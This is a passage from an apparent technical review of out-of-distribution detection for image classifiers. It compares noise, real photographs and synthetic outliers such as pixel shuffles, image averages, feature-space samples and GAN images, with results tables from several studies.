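ACET's search can add the fine detail and sharp steps that smooth noise lacks, so an ACET network cannot reliably identify an image as noise just because it lacks them. The network presumably learned a more robust way of recognising noise than the CEDA network did, but on CIFAR-10 this did not help it recognise photographs of unfamiliar things.

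## Noise compared with real images as training outliers

Studies of noise outliers appear to contradict each other. Hendrycks and colleagues found that outliers made with noise did not help at all with new images. In their 2020 study of certified detection, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein found that ACET worked much better with small real photographs than with smoothed noise. But Kristiadi and colleagues reported that smooth noise cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's average false positive rate from 52.4% to 31.0%. The results differ mostly because the groups used different outliers and averaged over different test images.

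### Outlier Exposure

In Outlier Exposure, the training outliers are a large and varied collection of real images. Hendrycks and colleagues usually trained a finished classifier for ten more passes over its labelled data, adding the uniform cross-entropy loss on the outliers. For SVHN and CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, excluding any that also appear in CIFAR. For classifiers of larger photographs, they came from the 22,000-class version of ImageNet, excluding the 1,000 classes in the standard version.

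The published averages cover both real-image test sets and synthetic sets of noise and blobs. The table averages only the real-image sets. It reports FPR95 with OOD images as the positive class, so the numbers are false-alarm rates on familiar images.

| Known classes | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.3% | 14.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 53.3% |
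| Tiny ImageNet | 65.3% | 3.5% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 67.3% | 40.5% |

The outliers did not have to resemble the test images. Training with natural photographs as outliers lowered the SVHN classifier's false alarm rate on icons and emojis from 11.4% to 0.3%. But real outliers also help little when the unfamiliar images are very close to the known classes. On 69 kinds of scene that are not in Places365, the false alarm rate was 87.3% before Outlier Exposure and 87.5% after. For the CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs, the rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%.

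Hendrycks and colleagues used the ten extra passes to save time. When they instead included the outliers from the start of training, a CIFAR-10 network's average false alarm rate over all test sets fell from 9.5% to 6.2%, and its classification error fell from 5.3% to 4.3%.

### Noise added to photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues made the outliers that the network "quickly memorized" by distorting images with noise, rather than from pure noise, and describe one version as Gaussian noise added to the classifier's own training images. A noisy photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so only the noise distinguishes the version the network has to be unsure about from the one it has to be confident about. The network can satisfy the loss completely by learning to recognise the noise, but this doesn't help it with clean photographs of unknown things, which have no such noise.

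Noisy photographs are a worse choice than pure noise in one respect. A network can recognise pure noise by its texture or by the absence of any known object, but it can recognise noisy photographs only by their texture, because the object is still there. Their failure as training outliers is therefore little evidence about smooth noise. Hendrycks and colleagues also give no figures for their conclusion and limit it to complex labelled data, so it may not hold for digits.

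### Smooth noise and ImageNet in the same experiment

Kristiadi and colleagues provide a much better comparison. They trained the same kind of network in three ways: with no outliers, with smooth noise as outliers, and with ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels as outliers. They used the uniform cross-entropy loss for both kinds of outlier, with 128 outliers and 128 labelled images in each step.

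The published false positive rates are averages over six test sets, two of which were uniform noise and smooth noise. A network trained on smooth noise naturally does well on smooth noise, so the table also shows averages over only the four sets of real images.

| Known classes | Test sets | Ordinary training | Smooth noise | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | all six | 22.4% | 11.4% | 2.1% |
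| SVHN | four real | 21.8% | 17.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | all six | 52.4% | 31.0% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | four real | 47.9% | 39.9% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | all six | 81.0% | 60.1% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | four real | 77.2% | 71.8% | 64.7% |

(For CIFAR-100, the averages over real sets use SVHN values of about 81%, 60% and 54%, worked back from the six-set averages.)

On all six sets, smooth noise appears to provide 72% of the improvement that ImageNet brings to the CIFAR-10 classifier. On the four real sets its share is 47%, and most of that comes from one of them:

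| Test images for the CIFAR-10 classifier | Ordinary training | Smooth noise | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth noise | 35.1% | 0% | 14.2% |
| Uniform noise | 87.7% | 26.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 34.5% | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| LSUN classrooms | 53.3% | 49.0% | 28.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 42.4% | 44.9% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2% | 58.2% | 57.8% |

Kristiadi and colleagues do not list the noise-trained network's result on smooth noise, but their average only comes out right if it is 0%.

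The noise column adds up to 128.1 points less than the column for ordinary training. The two noise sets account for 96.1 points, the house numbers for 27.2 and the remaining three sets for 4.8, although one of them got worse. The average on those three sets was 52.3% with ordinary training, 50.7% with smooth noise and 37.5% with ImageNet. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the corresponding averages were 75.9%, 75.7% and 68.2%.

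Hein and colleagues found the same pattern with CEDA, using a different network and loss, although Hein worked on both papers. On house numbers, smooth noise even did slightly better than ImageNet.

Differences of two or three points in these tables may be due to chance. The averages are over five prediction runs, and an ordinary network gives the same answer on every run, so they don't show how much retraining the networks would change the results.

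### Where smooth noise came closer

Smooth noise did best on Fashion-MNIST, with ten kinds of clothing as the known classes. False positive rates on real images were:

| Test images for the Fashion-MNIST classifier | Ordinary training | Smooth noise | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs in greyscale | 87.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| MNIST digits | 73.5% | 62.2% | 38.5% |
| Handwritten letters | 73.6% | 50.2% | 21.0% |
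| Handwritten Japanese characters | 73.7% | 47.4% | 37.4% |

Averaged over the four sets, smooth noise reduced the rate from 77.0% to 40.1%, which is 70% of the reduction achieved with ImageNet. The background could explain much of this. Fashion-MNIST shows each item on plain black, while smooth noise and photographs both fill the whole frame. A network that learned to give low confidence to images without a black border would reject nearly all the photographs. This would help less with digits and letters, which also have dark backgrounds. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the order of the results is consistent with it.

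For the SVHN classifier, training on smooth noise helped moderately on classrooms (from 19.7% to 9.0%) and on CIFAR-10 photographs (from 18.9% to 13.8%). Training on ImageNet images reduced both figures to 0.1% or less. Simple known classes make noise training work better, but they also make training on real outliers almost perfect.

### Easy cues in real outliers

Real photographs used as outliers can also contain shortcuts. ImageNet includes over a hundred breeds of dog, and "dog" is one of CIFAR-10's classes. Kristiadi and colleagues do not mention removing the overlapping images, so their CIFAR-10 network apparently had to be confident about dogs in CIFAR-10 but unsure about dogs in ImageNet.

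The network trained with shrunken ImageNet pictures as outliers seems to have learned to tell them apart from CIFAR-10 photographs. Its average confidence on CIFAR-10 test photographs was 96.9%, compared with 96.7% for the ordinary network. If it had relied only on what the images show, its confidence on dogs should have dropped. It probably relied partly on framing or on traces of how the pictures had been shrunk. The ImageNet pictures are not cropped around the labelled object, so the object is often small or off-centre.

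CIFAR-100 photographs have the same format and source as CIFAR-10, so a network that recognises outliers by differences in format or source would not recognise them as outliers. Consistent with this, training with ImageNet outliers lowered average confidence on CIFAR-100 only from 77.2% to 76.1%. Outliers from Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets, worked better, reducing the false alarm rate of Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 from 43.5% to 28.0%. The two experiments differ in their networks, training schedules and FPR95 conventions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

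Tiny Images is no longer available, so Kristiadi and colleagues used ImageNet. They also point out that outliers for specialised work such as medical image analysis have no clear source. Noise avoids both problems, and it never contains objects the classifier is meant to recognise, such as dogs.

### The cost in calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Kristiadi and colleagues sorted predictions on the known classes into 15 confidence bins and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

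| Known classes | Ordinary training | Smooth noise | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.9% | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 11.5% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.3% | 16.1% | 15.0% |

Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. Smooth noise worsened calibration for both CIFAR classifiers, but ImageNet outliers worsened it more on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so poorer calibration is a drawback of outlier training in general.

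It is hard to judge how much the rise in calibration error from 10.0% to 11.5% matters. The usual calibration error weights each bin by the number of images in it, but these figures are too large to have been calculated that way. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 94.8% accuracy and 96.7% average confidence, so its overconfidence exceeds its underconfidence by 1.9 points. Its underconfidence cannot exceed 3.3 points, the gap between its average confidence and 100%. The weighted error is the sum of overconfidence and underconfidence, so it can be at most 1.9 + 2 × 3.3 = 8.5%. The reported figures may count every bin equally, in which case the rise could come from a small number of images with middling confidence.

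Hendrycks and colleagues report that Outlier Exposure *improves* calibration, but they measured it on a different mixture of images. Half of their test images were out-of-distribution, and every prediction on those counted as wrong, so a network that becomes less confident about unfamiliar images automatically scores better. For a CIFAR-10 network, Outlier Exposure reduced the root-mean-square calibration error from 19.4% to 9.3%, with temperature scaling in both cases. The first kind of measurement is more relevant to an operator who expects almost no unfamiliar images.

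### From photographs to noise

Training on noise does little for photographs, but training on photographs does a lot for noise. Outlier Exposure changed the false alarm rates of Hendrycks and colleagues' classifiers on synthetic images as follows:

| Known classes | Gaussian noise | Two-valued noise | Blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.4% → 0.7% | 47.6% → 0.5% | 16.2% → 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3% → 12.1% | 39.0% → 17.1% | 58.0% → 12.1% |
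| Tiny ImageNet | 72.6% → 45.4% | 51.7% → 49.0% | 79.4% → 0.0% |
| Places365 | 37.1% → 9.4% | 60.4% → 13.5% | 73.7% → 0.1% |

The outliers included no noise. (Uniform noise did play a small part, as one of the validation sets that helped the researchers choose the weight of the outlier loss.)

The likely reason is that no single texture distinguishes thousands of kinds of photographs from the known classes. To be unsure about all of them, a network has to rely at least partly on whether it detects features of a known class. Noise contains no such features, such as wheels or fur, so the same rule makes the network unsure about noise too.

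The Tiny ImageNet results do not fit this explanation well. The classifier became excellent at rejecting real photographs but remained poor at rejecting both kinds of noise. Part of the problem is using the largest probability as the score. With 200 classes, a network might give one class a probability of 0.3 on a noise image and spread the other 0.7 evenly over the remaining 199. On a difficult photograph, it might also give its top class 0.3 but give almost nothing to most of the others. Both images get the same score, although the prediction for the noise image is much closer to uniform.

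Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also tried using the uniform cross-entropy as the score, since it takes every class into account. It is 5.6 in the first example, and in the second it would be about 13.6 if four classes shared nearly all the probability and the others had a millionth each. Using this score raised the Tiny ImageNet classifier's AUROC on Gaussian noise from 0.765 to 0.971, which shows that the network had learned to treat noise differently in a way that its confidence did not reflect.

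Training with photographs as outliers helps a classifier less on smooth noise than on uniform noise. Smooth noise is blurred, and its neighbouring pixels differ about as much as those in photographs. ImageNet outliers reduced the false positive rate of Kristiadi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier from 87.7% to 0.0% on uniform noise, but only from 35.1% to 14.2% on smooth noise. For CIFAR-100, the rate also fell to 0.0% on uniform noise, but only from 79.5% to 65.2% on smooth noise, where AUROC did not improve (0.770 before, 0.766 after).

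Training on one kind of noise also does not reliably make a network reject another kind. After training with smooth noise outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier still accepted 26.7% of uniform noise images, and the CIFAR-100 classifier accepted 73.3%. One type of Bayesian network for CIFAR-10 accepted 13.8% of uniform noise images when trained without outliers. Smooth noise outliers raised this to between 98% and 100% in three of the four ways of including them in training, while ImageNet outliers lowered it to 0.0% in all four.

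When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network, it improved on the hardest test images but became slightly worse at detecting noise, though they give no figures. This result suggests that a network also needs some easy outliers, and noise would be a simple way to supply them. Neither group reports training on noise and photographs together.

### How few real outliers can suffice

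Hendrycks and colleagues used only about 1% of Tiny Images in many experiments, and found that 50,000 of the pictures worked almost as well. The variety of the images mattered more than their number. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector finds more of the OOD images with fewer false alarms. The area was 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes added very little. Millions of smooth noise images have hardly more variety for a network than a single class does.

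In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) trained anomaly detectors with as few as one outlier. In this task, one class, such as "airplane", counts as normal and the detector has to flag everything else. They trained an ordinary two-class network to separate normal images from random photographs. On 30 ImageNet classes, about 256 random outliers were enough to beat the best previous method, which averaged 91.6% AUROC without any outliers. Training with the full collection of outliers gave 97.7%.

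They then searched for the best and worst single outliers for each of ten ImageNet classes. The two-class network reached an average AUROC of 75.5% when trained with the best outlier and 26.3% with the worst, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A second method, which also pulls normal images together in the network's feature space, reached 79.3% with its best outlier. The best-outlier scores are upper limits because the search used the test results to choose the image. With the second method, training with the best single outlier worked about as well as training with 32 random ones.

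So few outliers are enough only when the normal images are similar to one another. When Liznerski and colleagues treated all classes but one as normal, which is closer to a ten-class classifier, the networks needed more outliers. On photographs of manufactured parts, where the anomalies are small defects, random photographs hardly helped, regardless of their number. The two methods scored about 66% and 70%, compared with about 99% for the best specialised method. So real outliers can be as uninformative as noise if they differ too obviously from the normal images.

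Liznerski and colleagues also filtered the images by frequency. On CIFAR-10, the second method's best single outlier gave 77.7% with unfiltered images, 77.5% when a filter removed the fine detail and 68.8% when it removed the broad patterns. A good outlier therefore keeps much of its training value when blurred. For the class "ship", the best outliers were all brownish outdoor scenes, so the network may have learned little more than that ships tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

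This doesn't show that blurred photographs would work as outliers for a classifier of sharp ones. The filter was applied to the normal images, the outliers and the test images, so the network could not use blur to identify the outliers. If only the outliers were blurred, the network could recognise them by their missing detail, much as it can recognise smooth noise. Training one classifier with sharp outliers and another with blurred copies of the same pictures would show how much of the benefit comes from what the photographs depict and how much from their fine detail.

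### Synthetic images as tests of detectors

Noise is also useful for finding faults in a detector after training. Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled their 17 kinds of synthetic image, with 400 images of each, for this purpose in 2023. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of ImageNet photographs, and the detector fails on a kind of synthetic image if it also accepts more than 10% of those images. They recommend reporting the number of failures separately, because an average over many kinds of photograph could hide a serious weakness.

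One advantage of synthetic images is that they cannot contain a known class by accident, as real test sets often do. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random pictures from each of the popular OOD test sets for ImageNet and found that 59.5% of the usable ones from the Places set showed an ImageNet class. A good detector is penalised for recognising these objects, so the researchers built a new set of 5,879 photographs in 64 classes and checked every picture by hand.

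They compared plain softmax confidence with more elaborate detectors that use the network's features, the numbers that enter its last layer. One, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary. Another, ViM, measures how much of the feature vector lies in directions along which the features of training images vary little. The table gives false positive rates for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with and without earlier training on a larger version of ImageNet.

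| Earlier training | Detector | Photographs, 64 classes | Black | Horizontal stripes | Smooth noise | Two-valued noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Confidence | 64.7% | 0% | 60.5% | 0.8% | 0% |
| No | Mahalanobis | 65.8% | 100% | 87.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| No | ViM | 65.4% | 100% | 98.0% | 24.5% | 100% |
| Yes | Confidence | 47.2% | 0% | 13.5% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Yes | Mahalanobis | 49.6% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 42.5% |
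| Yes | ViM | 41.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 41.2% |

With earlier training, ViM did better than confidence on photographs but accepted every plain black, white and grey image. This is possibly because a featureless image activates very little in the network, so its features don't point strongly in any unusual direction. Both feature-based detectors and a variant of the Mahalanobis distance failed several of the 17 tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks.

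A detector can do well on both photographs and synthetic images. Bitterwolf and colleagues got their best results on photographs by combining the Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer, a network of a different design with the same earlier training. That combination also accepted none of the black, striped or noisy images. Its success depended on the network as well as the detector, so engineers have to test each pairing separately.

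Plain confidence passed all of these tests except the stripes. Although none of these networks had trained on noise outliers, the two ConvNeXts accepted 0.8% and 2.2% of smooth noise images, compared with about 82% for Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The newer smooth noise images are larger and often have broader blotches, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, ImageNet classifiers like these make so few errors on smooth noise that training on it could hardly improve them there, and the striped images would be a more informative place to start.

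## Synthetic outliers that keep some image structure

A network can recognise plain noise by its texture or lack of outlines, so several groups have tried synthetic outliers that look more like photographs. Each method removes some easy cues but usually introduces another. An outlier that keeps more of a photograph is also more likely to show one of the known classes, in which case training penalises the network for a correct prediction.

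| Outlier | Cue it removes | Cue that remains or appears | Does it show a known class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy of a training image | missing objects and outlines | grain | yes |
| Jigsaw of a training image | grain | straight seams | in pieces |
| Average of two training images | seams | faded contrast, overlapping outlines | yes, usually two |
| Altered features inside the network | everything visible in pixels | combinations of features that no image produces | possibly, if the change is small |
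| Generated image | most of the above | traces of the generator | yes, if the generator works well |

The studies below follow different FPR95 conventions, so their FPR95 figures are comparable only within one study.

### Noise contrastive priors

Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, train a network to be uncertain about noisy copies of its own training inputs. They developed the method for regression, where a network predicts a number, such as a flight's delay in minutes, instead of a class. The prediction is a bell curve over possible values, and a wider curve means more uncertainty. Training minimises

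average of −log p(y|x) over the labelled data + γ × average over noisy copies x̃ of KL(wide curve ‖ prediction at x̃).

Here x̃ is a training input x plus Gaussian noise, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and γ sets the weight of the second term. The wide curve is centred on the correct answer y. If a flight was 20 minutes late, the network should predict a value close to 20 from the original inputs and a wide range around 20 from the noisy ones.

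Noisy copies of training images lie just outside the training data. Hafner and colleagues hypothesise that a model trained to be uncertain on them will also be uncertain on everything farther out. This may not always hold. In two-dimensional experiments by Vernekar and colleagues, classifiers trained with a tight band of outliers around the classes still assigned high confidence to many distant points.

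The main tests used active learning, in which a program repeatedly picks the examples whose labels would be most informative. The first task was to predict a wavy curve from one input. Training points came from two bands of the input range, and the test points included the gaps around them. Without noisy copies, the root-mean-square error was 1.46 for an ordinary network and 0.75 for a Bayesian one. Adding noisy copies lowered the Bayesian network's error further, and the amount of noise mattered little above a small minimum.

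The second task was to predict flight delays from eight inputs. The networks started with 10 labelled flights and got 10 more after every 50 passes over the data. Noisy copies again helped the Bayesian network on later flights, while the networks without them overfitted to the few labels they had. But when Hafner and colleagues trained on all 700,000 flights, the benefit disappeared. The average negative log probability was 4.38 both with and without noisy copies, and the error was 24.7 minutes with them and 24.6 without.

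### Why noisy copies are harder to use with photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues cite this work when they report that noise-distorted images failed as outliers for image classifiers. They don't analyse the failure, but at least three differences could explain it.

In the one-input task, each input is a single number, so the network can respond only to its value, not to whether noise was added. A noisy photograph, however, has visible grain. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a CIFAR-10 image raises the mean squared difference between neighbouring pixels by 0.02, more than doubling the average of about 0.017.

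Noise in the one-input task also moves training points into the gaps where some of the test points lie, but noise added to a photograph doesn't move it towards other photographs. Although two random CIFAR-10 photographs differ by about 0.35 per pixel value, adding that much noise to a picture of a cat produces the same cat under heavy static.

The third difference is the target. Hafner and colleagues keep the wide curve centred on the correct answer, so the network can still recognise what a noisy input represents. A classifier trained towards an even split is taught to give "cat" and "truck" the same probability on a noisy image of a cat. A closer equivalent would lower the confidence but keep "cat" as the most probable class.

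Hafner and colleagues left image classification to future work. For images, they suggested using correlated noise, such as a mixture of two images, instead of changing each pixel independently.

### Jigsaws

Hendrycks and colleagues make a jigsaw by cutting a training image into 16 equal patches and shuffling them. In a CIFAR image, each patch is 8 × 8 pixels. The texture inside each patch stays natural, without grain, but there are seams between patches. Of the 992 horizontal pairs of neighbouring pixels in a colour channel, 96 cross a seam. The seams fall in the same columns unless a random crop shifts them, so a network could learn to detect abrupt changes there. A patch can still show a cat's ear, and on average one of the 16 patches stays in its original place.

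They used jigsaws only as validation images for choosing settings, mainly the weight of the outlier loss. Their other validation images included uniform noise, averages of two images, photographs with speckle noise, and photographs with shifted, reordered or inverted colour channels. Easy cues do less harm here because the network never trains on these images and so cannot learn to exploit the cues.

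### Shuffling part of the pixels

Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, did train on partly shuffled images. The method shuffles single pixels instead of patches, and it can leave most of the picture untouched. One version picks the pixels at random. A targeted version tries to destroy the object and keep the background:

1. It calculates how strongly each pixel affects the score of the correct class.
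2. It selects the pixels with the largest values, for example the top 10%, or 102 pixels in a CIFAR image.
3. It shuffles the selected pixels among themselves.
4. It trains the network to give the correct class on the original image and an even split on the altered one.

Regmi also tried adding Gaussian noise to the whole image, or a multiple of the gradient from step 1. Adding the gradient damages the object but raises the score of its class, which should make the outlier harder to reject. The table gives the average FPR95 over five collections: MNIST, SVHN, textures, and the scene collections iSUN and Places365. The results for noisy copies and added gradients use the best setting for each classifier.

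| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies | 8.6% | 42.6% |
| Gradient added | 9.3% | 39.2% |
| All pixels shuffled | 10.0% | 36.6% |
| Random 20% of pixels shuffled | 7.7% | 34.2% |
| Most important 10% of pixels shuffled | 8.1% | 29.9% |

Shuffling all of a photograph's pixels gives the permuted-pixel noise used in earlier experiments. Keeping 80% or 90% of the photograph intact did better than full shuffling, by about two points on CIFAR-10 and by up to seven on CIFAR-100. Noisy copies keep the whole picture, but they did worse than fully shuffled images on CIFAR-100.

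All these figures are far better than those of an ordinary network with softmax confidence, which had an FPR95 of 29.9% on CIFAR-10 and 57.5% on CIFAR-100. The outliers can't be credited with the whole difference, because Regmi also standardised the features that enter the last layer, which limits how large the class scores can become, and replaced confidence with a detection score called SCALE. The comparison doesn't include these changes without outliers. SCALE alone didn't help an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where it had an FPR95 of 63.2%. But LogitNorm, a training method that limits the class scores in a related way and uses no outliers, reached 14.0% on CIFAR-10 and 52.4% on CIFAR-100. I think these results suggest that outliers matter more on CIFAR-100, but confirming this would require a direct test.

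The results also depend on the test sets. In the same study, the CIFAR-100 classifier had an average FPR95 of 46.8% when trained on real outliers from Tiny ImageNet, compared with 29.9% for targeted shuffling. More than half of that gap comes from iSUN, where the figures were 50.9% and 1.9%. On Places365, which also shows scenes, targeted shuffling had an FPR95 of 54.3%. The large difference between these two scene datasets suggests that the network was reacting to how the iSUN images were processed, perhaps to resizing faults like those in the standard LSUN set.

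The best evidence for keeping structure comes from Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto photographs of water and land. About 90% of the training birds have the matching background, so a network can learn to classify the background instead of the bird. The unfamiliar test images are backgrounds with no bird. In runs that differed only in their outliers, the FPR95 was 19.5% with 5% of the pixels shuffled at random, 30.2% with 20% shuffled, and 45.2% with all of them shuffled. It was 13.2% with the same 5% amount of targeted shuffling. Light shuffling probably works better because it keeps the background, so the network learns that water alone doesn't justify confidence.

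Partial shuffling did not always help. On unfamiliar car models, a classifier trained with targeted shuffling had an FPR95 of 63.8%, worse than the 58.2% of an ordinary network with softmax confidence. Adding the gradient instead gave 40.8%.

Training with these outliers lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 95.06% to 94.95%, even though a cat with 20% of its pixels shuffled is still recognisable. The network can presumably tell the altered images from clean ones by their speckles, the same kind of shortcut that plain noise offers.

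### Averages of two images

Averaging two photographs produces an outlier without grain or seams. Hendrycks and colleagues use both the arithmetic mean, (a + b)/2, and the geometric mean, √(ab), of each pair of pixel values. Geometric averages are darker. For example, values of 0.9 and 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. Arithmetic averaging of two unrelated images with equal contrast lowers the standard deviation of pixel values by 29%, and it halves the contrast of an outline where the other image is flat. A network could therefore recognise averages by their faint, overlapping outlines.

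The content of the averaged images is a bigger problem. A sensible prediction for an average of a cat and a truck is 0.5 for each, but an even split over ten classes gives each only 0.1. In CIFAR-10, about one in ten random pairs even comes from a single class.

MixOE, a method that Regmi includes for comparison, mixes training images with real outliers instead. The results were inconsistent:

| Known classes | Ordinary training | Real outliers | MixOE |
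|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 57.5% | 46.8% | 68.8% |
| Aircraft models | 63.8% | 56.8% | 70.6% |
| Car models | 58.2% | 60.3% | 42.0% |

Mixing helped with unfamiliar cars but did worse than ordinary training in the other two cases. Mixing also requires real outliers, so it loses the main practical advantage of synthetic ones.

### Outliers inside the network

Some methods create outliers among the features that enter the last layer, rather than in the pixels. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS, 2022) fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and draws outliers from its tails. Li and Zhang (2025) instead use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling technique that follows long, gradient-guided paths, to obtain more varied outliers.

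Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, object that the features of real classes often don't form a simple bell shape. Their method, GCOS, works as follows:

1. At the start of each pass over the data, it computes the features of some labelled images that it keeps out of training. For each class, it records the 95th and 99th percentiles of their Mahalanobis distance from the class average.
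2. From recent training images, it finds the directions in which the features of each class vary least.
3. It starts at the class average and searches along one of these directions for the points where the distance reaches the two percentiles.
4. It places an outlier at a random position between these points, so that the outlier is neither too easy nor too similar to real data.
5. An extra loss term pushes the scores of outliers and real images apart.

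Pixel cues cannot arise here, but the outliers may still be easy to recognize from their features. If the 128 features were independent and normally distributed, an outlier would lie about 12.5 standard deviations from the average in one direction and exactly at the average in the other 127, which no real image does. The outliers also enter after the layers that process pixels, so training on them can directly change only the last layer.

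Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS on unfamiliar images that closely resemble the known ones: digits in new colours, new dog breeds, damaged versions of known industrial objects, and retinas with other diseases. The table gives AUROC. NCIS is a 2024 method that generates outlier images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step.

| Method | Digits | Dogs | Objects | Retinas | Mean |
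|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0.856 | 0.884 | 0.949 | 0.697 | 0.846 |
| VOS | 0.947 | 0.993 | 0.804 | 0.705 | 0.862 |
| NCIS | 0.967 | 0.994 | 0.965 | 0.753 | 0.920 |
| GCOS, main result | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.792 | 0.935 |
| GCOS, mean of five runs | 0.929 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.766 | 0.914 |

GCOS beats NCIS in the main result, but averaged over five runs it is slightly behind NCIS and also does worse than VOS on digits and dogs. On the usual CIFAR tests, GCOS had the same mean AUROC as bell-shaped sampling for CIFAR-10 (0.908) and a lower one for CIFAR-100 (0.785 against 0.808). With 100 ImageNet classes, the two were practically equal, at 0.943 and 0.941. Choosing more carefully where to put feature outliers therefore seems to help on some specialised datasets, but not in general.

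### Generated images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that produces images and a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. Lee and colleagues trained a GAN together with the classifier, so that the generated images would lie close to the known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues reran this method with its default settings and then trained the resulting classifier further on real outliers:

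| Training | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3% | 0.881 | 66.6% | 0.672 |
| With GAN images | 37.3% | 0.896 | 66.2% | 0.693 |
| With GAN images, then real outliers | 11.8% | 0.972 | 49.0% | 0.779 |

On CIFAR-10, GAN images improved AUROC but worsened FPR95. This can happen if the network separates most unfamiliar images better but becomes more confident about the hardest few. Real outliers improved both measures much more. The default settings may have disadvantaged the GAN, because Lee and colleagues had tuned their method separately for each test set.

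GAN images did better in a 2025 experiment. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier took about 10,000 images from BigGAN, a larger generator trained only on the classifier's own training images. A good generator trained this way produces recognisable cats and trucks, which would be poor outliers, so they fed it random numbers with twice the usual variance to make the images less realistic.

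They then altered each image x in a single step:

x̂ = x − ε · sign(gradient of E at x), with E(x) = −log Σ exp(fₖ(x)).

E is the *energy*, which is low when at least one class score fₖ is high. Unlike softmax confidence, it changes when all the scores rise or fall together. The step moves every pixel value by ε = 0.5 in the direction that lowers the energy, so the outlier looks more familiar to the network. Finally, they trained a finished classifier for ten more passes with uniform cross-entropy on the altered images. As a control, they added random Gaussian noise to the GAN images instead. The FPR95 figures, with either confidence or energy as the detection score, were:

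| Training outliers | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-100, confidence | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 54.2% | 43.7% | 47.5% |
| GAN images | 21.2% | 48.8% | 28.9% | 42.4% |
| GAN images with random noise | 17.4% | 43.5% | 16.3% | 31.2% |
| GAN images with targeted changes | 16.9% | 42.0% | 16.0% | 24.7% |

Adding random noise to GAN images gave 63% to 98% of the improvement that the targeted changes gave over unaltered GAN images. However, two of the eight test sets were Gaussian noise and uniform noise. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with confidence as the score, a gain of about 15 points on each of those two sets would account for the whole average gain from random noise. The averages therefore don't show that noisy GAN images help with photographs.

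More realistic images are not necessarily better outliers either. Dream-OOD, a method from 2023, uses a diffusion model to generate photo-realistic images near the edges of the known classes. In Regmi's comparison on 100 ImageNet classes, with energy as the score, Dream-OOD lowered the average FPR95 from 47.0% to 36.0%. Using training images altered with the gradient as outliers gave 23.1%, though again with standardised features. Nearly all of the difference came from textures, and Dream-OOD did better on photographs of plants and animals, with 14.5% against 18.1%.

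### Cost compared with plain noise

Plain noise and random partial shuffles each roughly double the computation in a training step. Targeted shuffles and the one-step change of Botschen and colleagues each require an extra gradient calculation, bringing the total to about three times that of ordinary training. ACET's 40 steps bring it to about 42 times. More steps may not be worth the extra computation, since Botschen and colleagues found that a stronger, multi-step search gave consistently worse results than a single step. Their method also needs a trained generator, and diffusion methods generate every outlier with a large model.

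Feature outliers do not pass through the layers that process pixels, so they avoid the extra computation of doubling the batch. But GCOS has to search for outliers separately for each class. Karzanov and Detyniecki measured how long this search takes on one graphics processor: 36 milliseconds per batch with 10 classes, 380 milliseconds with 100 and 3.8 seconds with 1,000. With 100 classes and 1,600 batches, that adds about ten minutes to each pass over the data. The computation that plain noise requires does not depend on the number of classes.

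## Noise shown before or after the main training

CEDA mixes noise into every batch of labelled images. Two methods published in 2026 use noise before or after the main training instead. One trains a new network on noise before training it on photographs. The other leaves a finished classifier unchanged and trains a small additional model on noisy copies of the classifier's training images.

### Warm-up with random labels

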